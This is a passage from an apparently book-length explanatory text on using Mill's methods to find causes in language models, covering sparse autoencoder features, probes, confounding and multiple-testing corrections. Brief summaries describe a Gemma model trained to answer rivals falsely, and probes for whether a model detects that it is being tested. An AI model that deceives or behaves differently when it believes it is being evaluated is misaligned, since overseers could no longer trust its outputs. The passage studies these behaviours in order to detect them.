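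*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly connected to the model. The sparsity penalty reflects the researchers' expectation that a description using few features will be meaningful, and it can favour the wrong features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because it can then describe a blue square with one active feature instead of two.

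Suppose that "blue" and "square" are directions at right angles, and that a blue square has a strength of 1 in each. Two separate features with values of 1 add a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, has a value of √2 and adds a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the combined feature has the lower loss. This is a problem for Mill's methods, because elimination can't separate two circumstances that are listed as one.

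The text used in step 1 also affects which causes are on the list. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have them. An investigator who wants to know why a model refuses could therefore leave the cause off the list by picking the wrong dictionary.

### Different runs give different lists

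If an autoencoder found the model's true units, changing the autoencoder's size or random starting weights would make little difference to what it found. Several studies have tested this by comparing directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. When they compared the two smallest autoencoders, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features had no counterpart in the smaller one with a similarity of at least 0.7. One was for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

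But many features in larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the decoder directions of another autoencoder with 49,152 features, and it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. They concluded that no single dictionary size gives a list that is both complete and made of indivisible features.

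The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in these weights. The two runs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B. Some features found in only one run were easy to interpret, so any single run is likely to miss good candidates.

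Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 runs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and 16,384 features per run. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training helped at first, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, perhaps partly because Paulo and Belrose required encoder directions to match as well as decoder directions.

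Stability also depended on the autoencoder's design. With the older design, which uses the penalty in the formula above, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable. But it reconstructed the activations less accurately, capturing 83% of their variance compared with 89% for TopK.

The unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction, taking four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable ones still did much more damage. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. An investigator looking for the cause of a "positive" label can therefore train several autoencoders and start with the features that recur across them.

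An unstable feature isn't always spurious. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as age, temperature and colour along curved surfaces, and that features often cover a surface in patches. Many different sets of patches cover the same surface equally well, so two training runs can divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues' results fit this account, because their unstable features occupied much the same region of the activations from run to run, though the individual directions differed.

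If praise worked this way in our review-labelling model, one feature might cover mild praise ("decent") and another strong praise ("superb"). Neither would appear in every positive review, so a program searching for a single cause would delete both.

### Features with gaps

*Feature splitting* occurs when several features divide one concept among them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a punctuation feature that becomes separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". An investigator who notices splitting can deal with it fairly easily by allowing the cause to be any one of several features.

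Chanin and colleagues also described a less visible problem, which they named *feature absorption*. In an autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", even though the model could correctly give that word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature's direction.

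The method of agreement would give the wrong result here. The model answers "S" for "short" while the "starts with S" feature is inactive, so the program deletes that feature as unnecessary, even though the information it represents produced the answer.

The cause is the same preference for fewer active features that produces "blue square". The word "short" always starts with S, so one feature can represent both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active features.

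Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of words that occur together in the training text. *C²R* (2026) penalises using features inconsistently across inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption without making reconstruction less accurate. According to *HiPACE* (2026), results on a benchmark that includes an absorption test favoured "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, at moderate levels of sparsity.

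An investigator can check for absorption by training a probe for the same concept and looking at inputs where the probe detects the concept but the feature is inactive. In our example, these would be reviews where the probe detects praise but A is inactive. If they all contain the word "excellent", a feature for that word has probably absorbed part of A.

### Interpretable features from untrained networks

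A feature with a clear meaning seems like a good candidate cause. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much can be inferred from a clear meaning. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models that had random parameters and so had learned nothing.

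For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation based on texts where the feature was active. It then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random versions. The two versions differed more in the smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

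One possible explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, since any given word is rare, and that even a random network preserves much of it. A feature can then have a clear meaning because of the text alone. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues' test also separates trained networks from random ones, because few features were stable across runs on a random version of GPT-2.

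### When the true cause is missing

Suppose our model labels a review "positive" whenever the reviewer recommends buying or seeing what they reviewed, but the dictionary doesn't contain this recommendation feature (R). Our list of candidate causes still has only praise words (A), exclamation marks (B), film as the topic (C), the first person (D) and more than 100 words (E).

| Review | A | B | C | D | E | R (not on the list) | Label |
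|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | positive |
| 10 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | positive |
| 11 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | negative |
| 12 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | negative |

Review 9 rules out B and E, and review 10 rules out C and D. Only A is left, and it is also consistent with the negative reviews, so the program returns A, praise words, as the cause. Every step is valid except the assumption that the cause is on the list. More reviews like these would only make the answer look more secure, because people who recommend things usually praise them too.

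Two kinds of review would expose the mistake. "Buy this toaster, you won't regret it" recommends the product without praise words and gets the label "positive", so A isn't necessary. "Beautiful photography and a wonderful cast, but skip it" has praise words and gets the label "negative", so A isn't sufficient. Either review leaves the program with no candidates. It therefore helps to write reviews that separate the leading candidate from whatever usually accompanies it, including things that no listed feature represents.

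### Deciding when a feature is present

Mill described an observer who notes every kind of circumstance but "leaves the quantity of each vague and uncertain". Anyone who turns activations into a table of yes and no faces this problem. Suppose that A has these values in three reviews:

| Value of A | Label | Present if above 0? | Present if above 0.5? | Present if above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | negative | yes | no | no |
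| 0.9 | positive | yes | yes | no |
| 3.1 | positive | yes | yes | yes |

With a threshold of 0, A is present in a negative review, so the program deletes it as insufficient. The program also deletes A if the threshold is 2, because A is then absent from a positive review and so counts as unnecessary. It keeps A only if the threshold is between 0 and 2.

Choosing whichever threshold keeps a feature on the candidate list is risky when there are thousands of features. If a feature is unrelated to the label and its values on five positive and five negative reviews fall in random order, there is a 1 in 252 chance that all the positives will be above some threshold and all the negatives below it. Out of 16,384 such features, about 65 would pass by luck. Fewer would pass in practice, because most features are zero on most inputs, but the investigator should still fix the threshold in advance or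 test it on new reviews.

A feature has a separate value at every token, so the investigator must also choose how to combine these values across a review. If A counts as present when its highest value passes the threshold, longer reviews have more chances to pass, and A becomes correlated with E. Averaging over the review avoids this, but may miss a single decisive phrase in a long review.

The autoencoder also applies its own cutoff. In the original design, a feature is active if its value is above zero. The later JumpReLU design learns a separate threshold for each feature. In a TopK autoencoder, whether a feature is active depends on how strong the others are. Li studied public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M that keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token, and found that other features often fell just short of the cutoff. Across five pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers, setting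 one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases.

Some of the differences between runs also come from this cutoff. Li described the connections between one run's features in terms of another run's features. This recovered 85% of the connections' strength using all of the second run's features, but only 47% using just its active ones. Most of the loss came from features slightly below the cutoff.

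These changes may affect the list more than the behaviour. In Li's test of subject–verb agreement, newly active features accounted for only 8% of the change in the logit difference. Still, a feature marked absent may have only just missed the cutoff. Recording the scores from before the cutoff shows how close it came, and lets the investigator use the method of concomitant variations, which needs no threshold.

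### Using an imperfect list

Mill wrote that we have divided things far enough once we can see which observations or experiments to make. He thought "we can hardly ever affirm" that we have reached their ultimate parts. Many interpretability researchers take a similar view. Paulo and Belrose call an autoencoder's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues suggest trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

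Some evidence suggests that this works. Sharkey and colleagues mention a single feature that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than the dataset's official labels. Bhalla and colleagues, who otherwise criticise treating features as separate units, note that researchers have used autoencoders to debug deployed models and to find possible biological markers of disease. A list can be good enough to predict or change a model's behaviour even if another list would have done equally well.

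Joshi and colleagues object that success of this kind may not carry over to new inputs. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can determine from that data which of them a feature represents. If all the enthusiastic reviews in a collection are about films, a feature that mixes praise with film would predict the label perfectly there, but it could fail on an enthusiastic review of a toaster. The investigator would then need to be ready to divide the facts further, as Mill advised.

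## Comparing recorded activations across many inputs

Once investigators have a behaviour to explain and a list of features, they can start comparing runs. The easiest way is to use recordings alone, without changing anything inside the network. The model labels a few hundred reviews, and the computer saves every feature's value and every output. Mill's method of agreement, his joint method and his method of concomitant variations all work on records like these.

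### Ranking features by how well they track the behaviour

Strict elimination deletes a feature after a single exception. In real recordings almost every feature has exceptions, because thresholds are rough and autoencoders leave gaps, so a strict program would usually delete everything. Researchers rank the features instead:

1. Collect runs in which the behaviour occurs and runs in which it doesn't.
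2. Reduce each feature to one number per run, such as its highest value at any token.
3. Score each feature by how much its numbers differ between the two groups.
4. Sort the features by score and keep the top of the list.

This is the joint method with rates in place of "always" and "never". If praise words (A) are active in 85% of the positive runs and 20% of the negative ones, A's score could be the difference, 65 points. Other scores use the strength of the feature. *Cohen's d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within a group, so a feature that averages 3 in positive runs and 1 in negative runs, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, has a d of 1. The *AUROC* is the chance that the feature is stronger in a random positive run than in a random negative one. It is 0.5 for a feature that does no better than chance and 1 for a feature that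 separates the groups perfectly. If the investigator has recorded the logit difference, they can correlate the feature's strength with it, which is the method of concomitant variations.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, followed these steps to look for features involved in reasoning. They took each feature's highest value in a passage, computed Cohen's d between worked solutions and ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 features. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) correlated features with whether a model's answer was right, kept the top 20, and had GPT-4o describe each one. Its autoencoder was trained on another model's summary of the text, so the features describe the written reasoning, not the activations of the model that wrote it.

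How the investigator sorts the runs in step 1 affects which features the comparison finds. Ma and colleagues sorted texts by their content, and many other researchers sort them by human labels. Both approaches find features that track a property of the text. To find features that track the model's behaviour, the investigator has to sort by the model's output. If the behaviour is labelling reviews "positive", for example, a sarcastic review that the model wrongly labels "positive" counts as an instance.

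### Descriptions, probes and mined rules

A person or another model that names a feature from the texts on which it is most active is using the method of agreement. The phenomenon is the feature's activity, and the circumstances are the words in those texts. This comparison identifies what activates the feature, but leaves out the model's output. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good description predicts when a feature will be active on new text but does not confirm the feature's causal role. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) likewise distinguishes the conditions in which a feature is active from the effects of changing it.

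A probe is trained to predict a known property from many activations at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the form of a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are set by training, and g turns the result into a prediction. Because the probe can weigh every activation, it can detect a property that no single feature represents. Low accuracy could mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

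Rule mining looks for combinations by marking each neuron as active or inactive on each input and searching for rules such as "when these labels occur, those neurons are usually active". The difficulty is the number of possible rules, since 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, before counting larger sets. *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) notes that methods that accept every frequent or statistically significant rule typically return millions of rules, most of them spurious or redundant.

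The program ExplaiNN keeps a rule only if it helps to compress the data. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 1,000 images. Listing which 100 takes about 464 bits. Now suppose 100 images are labelled "totem pole" and the neuron is active on 95 of them. With the rule "totem pole → this neuron", it takes about 26 bits to specify which of the totem pole images activate the neuron and 43 bits to list the five other images that do. The total is 69 bits, plus a few more for stating the rule, so ExplaiNN keeps it. A coincidental rule with many exceptions would save fewer bits than it takes to state.

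Fischer and colleagues ran the program on image classifiers and got between a few hundred and 3,000 rules per pair of layers. One rule connected seven breeds of dog, including pugs and Pekinese, with five neurons that together represented the breeds' characteristic face. Pictures of what each individual neuron responded to revealed little. To check that the rules mattered, which the recordings alone could not show, they intervened by setting to zero the weights from each class's neurons to that class's output. Accuracy fell to zero for most classes, a much larger drop than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen weights.

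### Why a feature can track a behaviour without causing it

All these methods can pick out a feature that tracks the output without affecting it, because the input determines every activation in the network as well as the output. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer whose activations accurately predict that a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might represent some other concept that influences both those activations and the refusal.

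The invented review-labelling model shows how large the resulting error can be. The investigator records activations on 400 reviews, 200 with praise words (A) and 200 without. People who write praise also tend to use exclamation marks (B), so B is active in 160 of the reviews with praise and 40 of those without. The model labels 90% of the reviews with praise "positive", and 10% of the others, whether or not B is active.

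| Features active | Reviews | Labelled positive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| A only | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| B only | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Neither | 160 | 16 | 10% |

B is associated with positive reviews only because it tends to occur with A. Of the 200 reviews with exclamation marks, 148 are positive (74%), compared with 52 of the 200 without (26%). This 48-point gap would put B near the top of a ranking. But among reviews with praise, the rate is 90% with or without exclamation marks, and among reviews without praise it is 10% either way.

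Comparing reviews within groups in this way is called *adjustment*. To estimate how often the label would be "positive" if B were always active, the investigator takes the rate of "positive" labels among reviews with B in each group, weights it by the group's share of all reviews, and adds the results: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. The same calculation for reviews without B also gives 50%, so the estimated effect of B is zero.

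An ablation would confirm this. If B were set to zero in every run, the model would still label 200 of the 400 reviews "positive". Someone who used the 26% to predict the result would have expected about 104.

A confounder can also hide a real cause. If exclamation marks did push the label towards "positive" but mostly occurred in angry reviews, the effect of the angry content could offset that push and leave B with no overall association with the label.

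### When adjustment works

Adjustment gave the right answer because four conditions held, each of which can fail: A was on the list, the investigator measured it correctly, both groups contained reviews with and without B, and nothing else connected with B affected the label.

Suppose the autoencoder's feature for praise is sometimes inactive when it should be active, as the "starts with S" feature was on "short". It misses 50 of the 200 reviews with praise, and 40 of those 50 have exclamation marks. The group in which A appears inactive then contains 250 reviews. In that group, 40 of the 80 reviews with exclamation marks are positive (50%), compared with 25 of the 170 without (15%). B now seems to have an effect of 35 percentage points, but only in reviews without praise, so the investigator might conclude that exclamation marks are a second cause that operates when praise is missing.

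The investigator must also avoid adjusting for anything that B itself influences. Suppose a later layer combines evidence from the whole review into a "good review" feature, and that feature determines the label. Comparing only reviews with the same value of that feature will make every earlier cause look irrelevant. This mistake is easier to avoid in a network than in medicine or economics, because the order of the layers is known. B can influence only features in later layers, so adjusting for features in its own layer or earlier ones does not risk this mistake.

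Unlisted confounders are harder to deal with. All the activations at one layer, across every token, determine the network's output, so comparing reviews that matched in everything at that layer except B would in principle rule out every confounder. No two of the 400 reviews come close to matching this well. Even ten yes-or-no features divide the reviews into 1,024 possible groups, most of them empty. A regression can adjust for more features by assuming that their effects add up, but in a network they may not.

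Adjustment fails completely when two features always occur together. If every review with praise had exclamation marks and no other review did, the second and third rows of the table would be empty, and A and B would form a cluster that adding more reviews like these could not split.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a real case of this, which he calls *perfect aliasing*. In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. With allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either.

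He trained such a probe on a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that always answered rivals falsely. In conversations with rivals, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for detecting the truth and 0.994 for detecting the prescribed answer, because the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth. The first figure alone could suggest that the model had hidden or lost the truth, but a second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, recovered the true bit perfectly. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, but it showed that the information was still there.

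The remedy is to collect the missing combinations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes that supposedly detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a test dataset.

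| Training data for the probe | Chat messages in benchmark format, classified as tests | Conversational test prompts, classified as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages | 94.5% | 0% |
| All four combinations | 7.2% | 100% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the format. The second probe's task was easier because its training data included examples of all four kinds, and the conversational prompts only roughly approximated real tests. Still, the experiment shows how much what a probe detects depends on the combinations in its training data. It does not show whether the model's output depends on either property.

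Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with their reasoning features. Worked solutions contain phrases such as "Let's break down" more often than other text does, so a feature that detects the phrase will rank highly as a reasoning feature. To test this, they inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that involved no reasoning. Across their 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the top 100 features. Another model then wrote counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features, and none of those features passed. The counterexamples were text without reasoning that activated the feature, and rewordings of real reasoning that didn't.

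Ma and colleagues used a strict test, in which a reasoning feature had to survive any rewording, and they acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features. They also suggest why a sparse autoencoder would favour phrases. In a simplified version of their calculation, a recurring phrase has a strength of 1 in one direction, and everything else about the reasoning has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. If λ is 0.4, the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.2 from every feature value and sets anything smaller to zero. The phrase keeps a value of 0.8, while nearly all the rest is removed. The investigator's list of candidate causes then includes the phrase, which is a confounder, but omits the reasoning that is the actual cause.

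### Information that a model contains but does not use

A property can be easy to read from a model's activations even if the model had no reason to learn it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes did about equally well on networks trained on mixed tenses, at 80% to 83%.

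Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random ones instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, which was still above chance. In another experiment, they gave networks the task of comparing the first letters of two strings and inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The networks' activations still revealed which strings contained a "c". These were small networks of an older kind than today's language models, but the explanation applies to any network. Activations are computed from the input and retain much of its information, whether or not the network uses it.

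Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a language model from Google, uses the information that probes can find in it. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new probe could beat always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for guessing the most common answer. Deleting this information from the last layer changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy only from 94.00% to 94.21%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. When the words were hidden from BERT, which made them harder to predict, the same deletion lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

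Deleting parts of speech or grammatical relations did far more damage, which seemed to show that BERT used them. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found a flaw in that evidence. Removing grammatical relations took 779 deletions and reduced accuracy from 94% to 9%, but 779 random deletions reduced it to 5%, because that many deletions destroyed nearly all the information. A more precise method needed only 41 deletions and reduced accuracy to 79%, while 41 random ones left it at 94%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, though much less than the original figures implied. The paper did not retest the beginnings of phrases.

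Newer studies find the same gap in larger models:

- *Attention heads.* *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) ranks a model's attention heads by how well probes on them detect each of several security flaws, and then disables the top 256 one at a time. The ranking had almost no correlation with the effect. For each flaw, the head with the most influence was somewhere between 64th and 249th place.
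- *Weak and strong probes.* *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Removing a direction with a score of 0.632 did nothing, although the score was statistically significant. Neither did removing one that scored 0.710. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but a direction can clearly be better than chance and still have no measurable effect.
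- *Parts of a probe.* Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, using the features of a sparse autoencoder. Of the 100 features that best matched the probe's direction, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Ablating features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Ablating features that matched only the probe changed 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%.

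The last result is weaker evidence against recordings than it seems, because Tiwari and colleagues matched features to the probe by comparing directions, without considering how active each feature was. When they also used recorded activations to choose features, ablating the top 16 changed 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many as before. The recordings improved the shortlist but could not show which of the features on it mattered.

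Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in human vision. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to tell what category of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it.

### False positives from testing thousands of features

Some features will track the behaviour by luck. By convention, a result is statistically significant if there is less than a 5% chance of getting one at least as strong when there is no real association. If an investigator tests 16,384 features that have nothing to do with the label, about 819 will pass. Collecting more reviews doesn't reduce this number, because the 5% is fixed. (The real count will be lower if many of the features are never active on the reviews, since these can't pass.)

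The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 16,384 features, each one has to pass at about 0.0003%, and the chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%. For a feature active in half of our 400 reviews, this raises the smallest statistically significant gap from about 10 percentage points to about 23, so the test will miss weak but real associations.

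The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false positives among the features that pass. The investigator chooses a rate q, sorts the features by p-value (the chance of a result at least that strong arising by luck) from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k / 16,384. The first k features pass. If q is 10% and 120 features pass, the cutoff is about 0.00073. About 12 of 16,384 unrelated features would fall under that cutoff by luck, which is 10% of 120. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this procedure for reporting which of many tests are significant.

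Features are often correlated, which affects the choice of correction. As *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) explains, Bonferroni is valid under any dependence, but Benjamini–Hochberg requires positive dependence. That is doubtful for a TopK autoencoder, because one feature's activity can push another out of the top k. Benjamini–Yekutieli doesn't require positive dependence, but with 16,384 features its p-value cutoffs are about 10 times lower than Benjamini–Hochberg's.

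Alternatively, the investigator can estimate how high the best of 16,384 scores would get by chance. To do this, they shuffle the labels among the reviews, score every feature again, record the highest score, and repeat the process several hundred times. The shuffling leaves the correlations between features intact. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports a real maximum of 31.55, against an average maximum of 1.43 over 200 shuffles, none of which reached the real value.

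The shuffle has to keep any groups in the data together. If the 400 reviews are 20 templates, each filled in with 20 product names, the investigator has closer to 20 independent cases than 400, and should shuffle whole templates.

An association picked for being the strongest will usually look stronger than it is, even if it is real. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searches 1,089 locations in a model for the one that best represents demographic identity. To avoid this bias, it chooses the location using three question templates and reports the score on a fourth. The number of tests can also grow unnoticed. An investigator who tries three thresholds, two ways of combining tokens and two measures of the behaviour has run 12 analyses per feature, or nearly 200,000 in total, even if the write-up reports only one.

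Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a more elaborate correction to the 512 of Pythia-70M's 32,768 features that were most active on film reviews. For each feature he generated a *knockoff*, an artificial feature with the same correlations to the other features but no connection of its own with the label. He then gave a classifier all the features and knockoffs, and a feature passed only if the classifier relied on it clearly more than on its knockoff. With a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed, so about 13 of them are probably false positives.

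Knockoffs have an advantage over testing features one at a time because the classifier uses all the features together, so exclamation marks would tend to fail once praise words were in the data. But this helps only if the real cause is among the 512 features. Enkhbayar describes the features that passed as genuine and the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which goes beyond the evidence. A feature can fail because its effect is weak or because another feature duplicates it. The labels also came from people, not the model, so the 129 features that passed carry information about whether a review is favourable but may not affect anything the model does.

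Corrections for multiple testing do not deal with confounding. In the 400 reviews, B's gap of 48 points is about twice what Bonferroni requires, and more reviews would only make it more significant. Corrections also do not show that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper notes that probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so running the same analysis on such a network is a useful extra check.

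### Ruling features out and making a shortlist

Recorded activations are most useful for disproving hypotheses. If a review gets a positive label when A is inactive, then A isn't necessary for that label, regardless of any confounders, provided that the investigator measured A and the label correctly. A could still be one of several causes or part of a combination.

A feature that is zero at every token of a run can be ruled out more firmly for that run. Ablating it would replace zero with zero, so its activity contributed nothing to the output. In a sparse autoencoder, this rules out most of the dictionary. However, another feature may have absorbed the concept, or the feature's absence may have affected the output, as when the model labels a review "positive" because it detected no complaints.

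A failed probe can also rule out a candidate. Elazar and colleagues argue that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information at that point. This holds only if the information is in a form the probe could read. Later layers are nonlinear and may use information that a linear probe misses, so the investigator should try a more flexible probe before dropping the candidate.

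A high score is mainly useful for deciding what to test next. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studies a network trained on particle-physics data, labels features by the tests they have passed. A feature associated with a concept is only a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if the association holds on new data and is stronger than for comparison features that are active about equally often, and "causal" only if changing it affects a later part of the network.

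Ablating each of 16,384 features on each of 400 reviews would take about 6.6 million runs, while ablating a shortlist of 20 would take 8,000. But too short a list may miss causes, as the attention heads ranked 64th to 249th show. It is also worth including features that are active alongside the leading candidate, since one of them may be the actual cause despite ranking lower.

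## Comparing matched inputs and matched models

The 400 reviews in the previous section differed in many ways, so the investigator needed statistics to separate praise from exclamation marks. The method of difference instead compares two runs that are as alike as possible, which leaves fewer differences to separate. Anyone with access to a model can write inputs that differ in only one word.

### Writing minimal pairs

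A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ as little as possible but produce different behaviour. "I loved this film!" and "I hated this film!" are a minimal pair if our invented model labels the first "positive" and the second "negative".

The easiest way to write many pairs is to fill in a template. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) has a language model list 100 subjects for each concept, then puts each subject into two short sentences with opposite endings, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, studied gender in GPT-J with pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is".

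Putting the difference at the end of the inputs helps, because in most language models the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences, even though the word has different meanings. With the two chefs, every activation before the last word is identical, so none of them can explain a difference in the output.

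Gender is one of the few concepts that allow such neat pairs, because many sentences have both a male and a female version, and switching between them clearly affects the next word. Fabien also tried American politics, with prompts such as "A state which is Republican is said to be", where the next word should be "red". This worked poorly, perhaps because there were too few examples or because GPT-J has no single direction for politics.

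Researchers often settle for less closely matched pairs. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly results with a request to text a friend about the quarter. The two requests differ in formality, but also in medium, audience and probably the length of the reply.

### Why a feature never differs alone

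Mill thought the method of difference could never work on whole societies. His example was whether restricting foreign trade makes a nation rich. To test this, we would need two nations with different trade policies but the same natural advantages, people, habits and laws. Mill argued that no such nations could exist even in principle, because two nations alike in everything else "would agree also in that". A nation's trade policy results from earlier causes, such as its situation and its people's opinions. If two nations' policies differ, some of those causes differ too, and they may affect wealth independently of trade policy.

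A neural network has the same problem. Each feature's value is a fixed function of activations in earlier layers, so if feature A is active in one run and inactive in another, some of those activations must also differ, and so must the input words. No two recorded runs will therefore differ in one internal feature and nothing else.

These earlier differences are harmless if they affect the label only through A. For example, "loved" might activate A, which then produces the label "positive". But "loved" might instead change other features that determine the label, while A has no effect on it. The recordings could look the same in both cases.

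Suppose that the features have these values in our minimal pair:

| Feature | "I loved this film!" | "I hated this film!" |
|---|---|---|
| A: praise words | 2.9 | 0 |
| B: exclamation marks | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C: film as the topic | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| D: the first person | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| G: complaints (a new candidate) | 0 | 3.1 |
| Label | positive | negative |

In this pair, changing "loved" to "hated" must have caused the label to change, because nothing else in the input changed and the network always gives the same scores for the same input. This conclusion requires no statistics, but it applies only to this sentence.

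The pair also shows that B and D did not carry the difference, since their values stayed the same. The behaviour might still depend on one of them, just as a lamp needs current as well as a bulb. The pair does not show whether the effect came through A, G, the small change in C, or something missing from the dictionary. Since the evidence cannot separate A, C and G, they form a cluster in the sense used earlier.

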